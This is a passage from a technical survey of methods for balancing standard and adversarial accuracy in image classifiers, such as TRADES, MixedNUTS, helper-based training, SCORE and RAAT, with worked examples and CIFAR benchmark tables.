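Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting the robust error into two parts. (They are not the group behind the certified MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested.) If a network fails on a picture under the worst allowed change, then either it already mislabels the unaltered picture, or it labels that picture correctly but some allowed change pushes it across the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. No picture falls into both groups, so

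robust error = standard error + boundary error.

If a network mislabels 8 of 100 images, and an attacker can make it mislabel 30 of the other 92, the standard error is 8%, the boundary error is 30% and the robust error is 38%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose true label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. The correct classifier has no standard error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error of 50% and a robust error of 50%, which is the lowest possible robust error. The example also shows excessive invariance, because the label-change distance is at most ε for every input, yet the classifier with the lowest robust error ignores the label changes.

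The TRADES loss has one term for each part of the error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalizes the difference between the outputs on the original picture and on its worst altered copy. Adversarial training instead compares the output on that copy with the label y. To find the worst copy, the algorithm first adds a little random noise to the picture, because the gradient of the penalty is zero at the original picture. It then takes several PGD steps that increase the penalty. Finally, it updates the weights to lower the sum of the two terms.

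The weight 1/λ sets the balance. Near zero, the method is ordinary training, and in the striped example a very large weight leads to the constant classifier. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, using a 20-step PGD attack to measure robust accuracy:

| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
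| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, standard accuracy changed by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights.

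TRADES can also be better than adversarial training on both measures. On a larger network (WideResNet-34-10), a penalty weight of 1 gave 88.64% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. A weight of 6 gave 84.92% standard and 56.61% robust accuracy. But the penalty still pushes the network to give the same answer throughout the ball, even if the true label changes inside it, so TRADES does not address invariance errors.

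Constrained training, described in a chapter of Alexander Robey's dissertation *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, has a similar trade-off parameter, ρ. Raising ρ lowered standard accuracy and raised robust accuracy for both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

### Mixing an ordinary network with a robust one

With TRADES, each new balance requires training a new network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead combined two finished networks, an ordinary one with probabilities g and a robust one with probabilities h:

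mixture = (1 − α) · g + α · h, with α between ½ and 1.

This works because robust networks are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. An attack can make an ordinary network wrong with a confidence close to 100%, so Bai and colleagues ignore its confidence and give its chosen class a probability of 1.

For example, let α = 0.8. On an unaltered picture of a dog, the robust network wrongly gives cat 45% and dog 40%, while the ordinary network gives dog 100%. The mixture gives cat 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 and dog 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52, which is correct. After an attack, the ordinary network gives cat 100%, but the robust network gives dog 60% and cat 20%. The mixture is still correct, with dog at 0.48 and cat at 0.36. In general, the ordinary network cannot change the robust network's answer if that answer leads every other class by more than (1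 − α)/α, which is 0.25 here.

To widen the gap between confident and unconfident answers, MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's scores before mixing. It standardises them, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which enlarges big leads and shrinks small ones. The algorithm chooses the settings as follows:

1. Collect the robust network's scores on unaltered pictures that it gets wrong and on attacked pictures that it gets right.
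2. For each of 512 combinations of settings, choose α so that a fixed share of the attacked pictures (98.5% on CIFAR) keep a lead large enough to resist the ordinary network.
3. Keep the combination under which the fewest of the wrong answers have such a lead.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture's standard accuracy was 7.86 points higher than the robust network's, and its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower. Starting from the best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, the mixture reached about 83.1% standard and 41.8% robust accuracy. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where errors on unaltered images fell by 29% and errors under attack rose by 5%, and on ImageNet, where errors on unaltered images fell by 12% and errors under attack rose by 3%.

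The ordinary network's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so they give an attacker no gradient to follow. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to address this, and the robust accuracies are only as reliable as that adaptation. They also found that the mixture balanced accuracy and robustness better than TRADES on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even when they enlarged the TRADES network to match the mixture's size.

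MixedNUTS greatly reduces the conflict between robustness and accuracy, but it requires running two networks. It probably reduces excessive invariance less, because if the robust network confidently classifies a digit as a 3 after it has been altered into a 5, the ordinary network cannot change the result.

### A radius for each picture

Any single radius is too large for some pictures and too small for others. Instance-adaptive adversarial training, which Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed in 2019, therefore keeps a separate radius for each training picture and adjusts it as training goes on:

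1. Attack the picture at a radius slightly above its current one. If the network still gives the right label, increase the radius by a small step.
2. If the network gives a wrong label even at the current radius, reduce the radius by a step. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Train on the worst change within the picture's own radius.

Balaji and colleagues reported higher standard accuracy for a slight loss of robustness.

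Margin-maximising training (MMA) directly increases the distance between training images and the decision boundary, up to a set maximum. For each image that the network labels correctly, the algorithm looks for the smallest change that flips the label and trains on the image with that change. For images that the network gets wrong, it trains on the original version.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for MMA and other methods. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MMA has 85.50% standard accuracy and 37.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.50% and 49.89% for adversarial training with weights averaged over the course of training. MMA's standard accuracy is therefore 2 points higher and its robust accuracy nearly 13 points lower, a worse trade-off than TRADES usually gives.

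Both methods use the distance to the network's own boundary in place of the label-change distance. This is reasonable if the network changes its answer roughly where people do, but an overly invariant network does not. Suppose a few faint strokes of brightness 0.2 turn a particular 1 into a 4 without changing the network's answer. An attack at 0.25 then fails to change the answer, and the instance-adaptive algorithm raises the radius to 0.25, although the true label changes at 0.2 and the radius should be smaller than that. These methods can reduce the accuracy conflict, but they can't be expected to find ε*(x) without labels from people.

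### Pulling the boundary back

Robust training may also move the decision boundary further than the radius requires. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that more examples have an excessive margin in the directions that attacks use as the training radius grows, and suggests that this excess may cause the drop in standard accuracy.

Suppose a training picture is at 0 on a line and the perturbation radius is 0.2. The decision boundary only needs to be 0.2 away. If training pushes it to 0.35, the network will mislabel any picture of the other class that is between 0.2 and 0.35.

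Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's helper-based adversarial training, published in 2022, adds training examples just beyond the radius to hold the boundary in place:

1. Find a harmful change r for the picture x within the radius, as TRADES does.
2. Record the label that an ordinarily trained network gives to x + r.
3. Create a helper example, x + 2r, with that label.
4. Train on the TRADES loss plus a weighted ordinary loss on the helper example.

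In the example on the line, the helper is at 0.4 and has the other class's label, so the boundary should settle between 0.2 and 0.4.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list the helper-example method at 59.19% standard and 23.75% robust accuracy, while their own TRADES run reached 55.39% and 24.51%. Helper examples therefore seem to raise standard accuracy by almost 4 points and lower robust accuracy by less than one point, though different researchers trained the two networks. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) combined helper examples that take little compute to make with methods that prevent robust accuracy from falling when training runs too long. This raised standard accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

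The method assumes that ε*(x) is larger than ε, since the network must keep its answer for perturbations up to ε, and that the label may change at a distance of 2ε. The second assumption is often false for photographs at the usual radius. Few people would relabel a picture altered by 16/255, and the helper's label comes from an ordinary network, which is easily fooled. Helper examples can therefore teach the network to respond to changes that don't matter.

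Helper examples may still reduce excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained at a radius of 0.1 ignored some meaningful changes of 0.3, and helper examples are meant to remove this sort of invariance. The standard and robust accuracies above do not measure this effect.

### A robust error that allows the label to change

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the conflict comes from the definition of robust error. For some pictures the true label is a matter of probability. Suppose 90% of people see a cat in a picture x and 60% see one in an altered copy x′. With p for the true probabilities and q for the network's, the usual robust error averages, over all pictures,

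max over x′ of KL( p(y | x) ‖ q(y | x′) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. A network that correctly gives "cat" a probability of 60% at x′ receives a penalty of

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

The true probabilities therefore do not minimise the robust error. Pang and colleagues replace p(y | x) with p(y | x′), so that each altered copy has its own correct answer, and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. In the example, the penalty for answering 60% is then zero. The best possible network under SCORE gives the true probabilities everywhere, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

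This definition assumes nothing about ε*(x). It still makes sense if the true label changes inside the radius, because a network whose answer changes with the label makes no error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also distinguishes this kind of robustness, which requires a correct answer on every nearby input, from the kind that requires only a correct answer on the central input and the same answer on nearby ones.

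In practice, nobody knows p(y | x′) for every altered photograph. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how the true probabilities change with the pixels, but the estimates were too noisy. They turned to a bound instead. If D is a true distance, which obeys the triangle inequality (KL does not), then

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C,

where R is the usual robust error measured with D, and C is the average, over pictures, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. Making R small therefore limits SCORE. But the left-hand side shows that SCORE rises again if R falls far below C, when the network has become smoother than the truth.

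In a one-dimensional example where C could be computed, it was about 0.12. SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, then began to rise once R had dropped below C. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why robust networks get worse when training runs too long.

The practical algorithm runs adversarial training or TRADES as before, but replaces the KL divergence in the loss with a squared distance. The distance is squared because the unsquared version worked poorly. Pang and colleagues report that, with a million generated images added to the training data, the method achieved top-ranked results on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

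This algorithm mostly improves the balance between standard and robust accuracy, whereas the definition would remove both conflicts. The algorithm still trains the network to give altered copies the original picture's label, and changes only the size of the penalty. The bound is also weakest where invariance errors occur. If every picture's label changes with certainty inside the radius, C is √2 under the Euclidean distance, which is the largest value SCORE can take, so the upper bound gives no information.

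### Allowing a share of exceptions

Another way to relax the requirement is to let the network change its answer on a small part of the ball. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a version with a tolerance κ, in which the network must assign one class to at least a fraction 1 − κ of the inputs around x. A chapter of Robey's dissertation presents training for probabilistic robustness as a balance between average and worst-case performance.

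The tolerance κ lets the correct classifier pass in the two-number task, where the true label is the sign of a. At the input (0.3, 0) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, a ranges from −0.1 to 0.7 within the ball, so the ordinary requirement forces errors. But a is negative in only one eighth of the ball, so the correct classifier gives the same answer over the other 87.5% and passes with κ = 0.15.

Probabilistic robustness allows exceptions within the ball, so a classifier that behaves correctly can meet the requirement. A classifier that labels the whole ball positive also meets it, so the requirement does not favour correct behaviour. Probabilistic robustness suits random noise better than deliberate attacks, because it gives up protection against an attacker, who does not choose changes at random. A network can be right on 99% of the ball and still have no robust accuracy.

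### Adding invariances that people have

Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce invariance errors directly. Randomising the overly robust feature would work in their artificial task, and they approximated this on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits, since small movements do not change how people label them.

In one experiment, networks were trained against an adversary that first rotates and shifts each digit slightly, then adds ℓ∞ noise with a radius between 0 and 0.4. High robust accuracy against this combined attack became harder to achieve as the radius grew. This difficulty is a good sign, because high robust accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.4 is evidence of excessive invariance.

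They then tested the networks on the digits that people had relabelled after changes of up to 0.4. At the same training radius, the networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than those trained without. But even the networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people less often than an undefended network did when their training radius was large.

The test also favoured augmentation, because the automated attack had rotated and shifted training digits to find good targets. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps to detect or prevent excessive invariance but isn't enough to train a network that avoids both kinds of error. Rauter and colleagues reached a similar compromise by training on altered digits with human labels. This addresses the problem more directly, but a person has to label each altered digit.

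### Training methods of 2025 and 2026

*Robust Alignment* (Wang and colleagues, April 2026) returns to the idea of a smaller radius for some pictures. Its first experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Boundary pictures were those that the network labels correctly but that an attack can flip within 0.8/255, a tenth of the radius. Reducing the changes made to these pictures in training to 0.8/255, or to nothing, hardly affected robust accuracy, and choosing a suitable small size for the changes improved standard accuracy. Reducing the changes made to the other pictures removed much of the robustness.

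This suggests that part of the loss in standard accuracy buys nothing, since the hardest altered pictures complicate the boundary without making the network more robust. The method, RAAT, has two parts:

1. Give boundary pictures a smaller, fixed radius, and give the others the full one.
2. Make two randomly cropped or flipped versions of each picture, attack both, and blend the two attacked versions. Train the network so that its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

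The second part is meant to make the network's activations shift in proportion to a change in the pixels, so that half the change produces half the shift. The table gives results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains the network to give similar outputs on two attacked versions of an image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
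|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

RAAT improves on adversarial training in every column, by between 0.6 and 2 points. Its lead over Cons-AT is at most 0.27 points, about the size of the variation between runs. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, Cons-AT's standard accuracy was almost a point higher than RAAT's. Adding RAAT to a stronger recent method on CIFAR-10 raised standard accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

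RAAT encourages the network to register changes to a picture, but only as long as the final label stays the same, so it doesn't prevent excessive invariance. If a change inside the radius turns one object into another, the network's internal activity may shift, but its answer will stay the same. The smaller radius doesn't solve this either, because it also depends on the network's own decision boundary. In their main results, Wang and colleagues report standard accuracy and accuracy under several attacks, but they don't test for invariance errors.

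The same holds for a paper from October 2026 that changes which weights adversarial training may alter. Wang, Ding and Wang found that 5% of the weights in a pretrained transformer received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting those weights to zero in the trained network cut its robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. (Standard accuracy also collapsed, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the weights matter for more than robustness.)

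The method, SAFT, uses one pass over the training data to find such weights, then freezes all the others and trains adversarially. On CIFAR-10 it beat LoRA, a standard way to adapt a large network by training small added matrices, by 3.04 points of standard accuracy and 2.83 points of robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. It also beat full adversarial training under all four attacks while training only 3.6% of the transformer's weights. SAFT keeps the usual loss and radius, so it belongs with the methods that set a balance.

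The tables on adversarial robustness in Robey's dissertation, published online in 2025, likewise report accuracy with and without attacks. None of them compares a network's answers with the labels people give to altered pictures. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues published would allow an easy first check, but they are MNIST digits, and the two 2026 papers use only CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.
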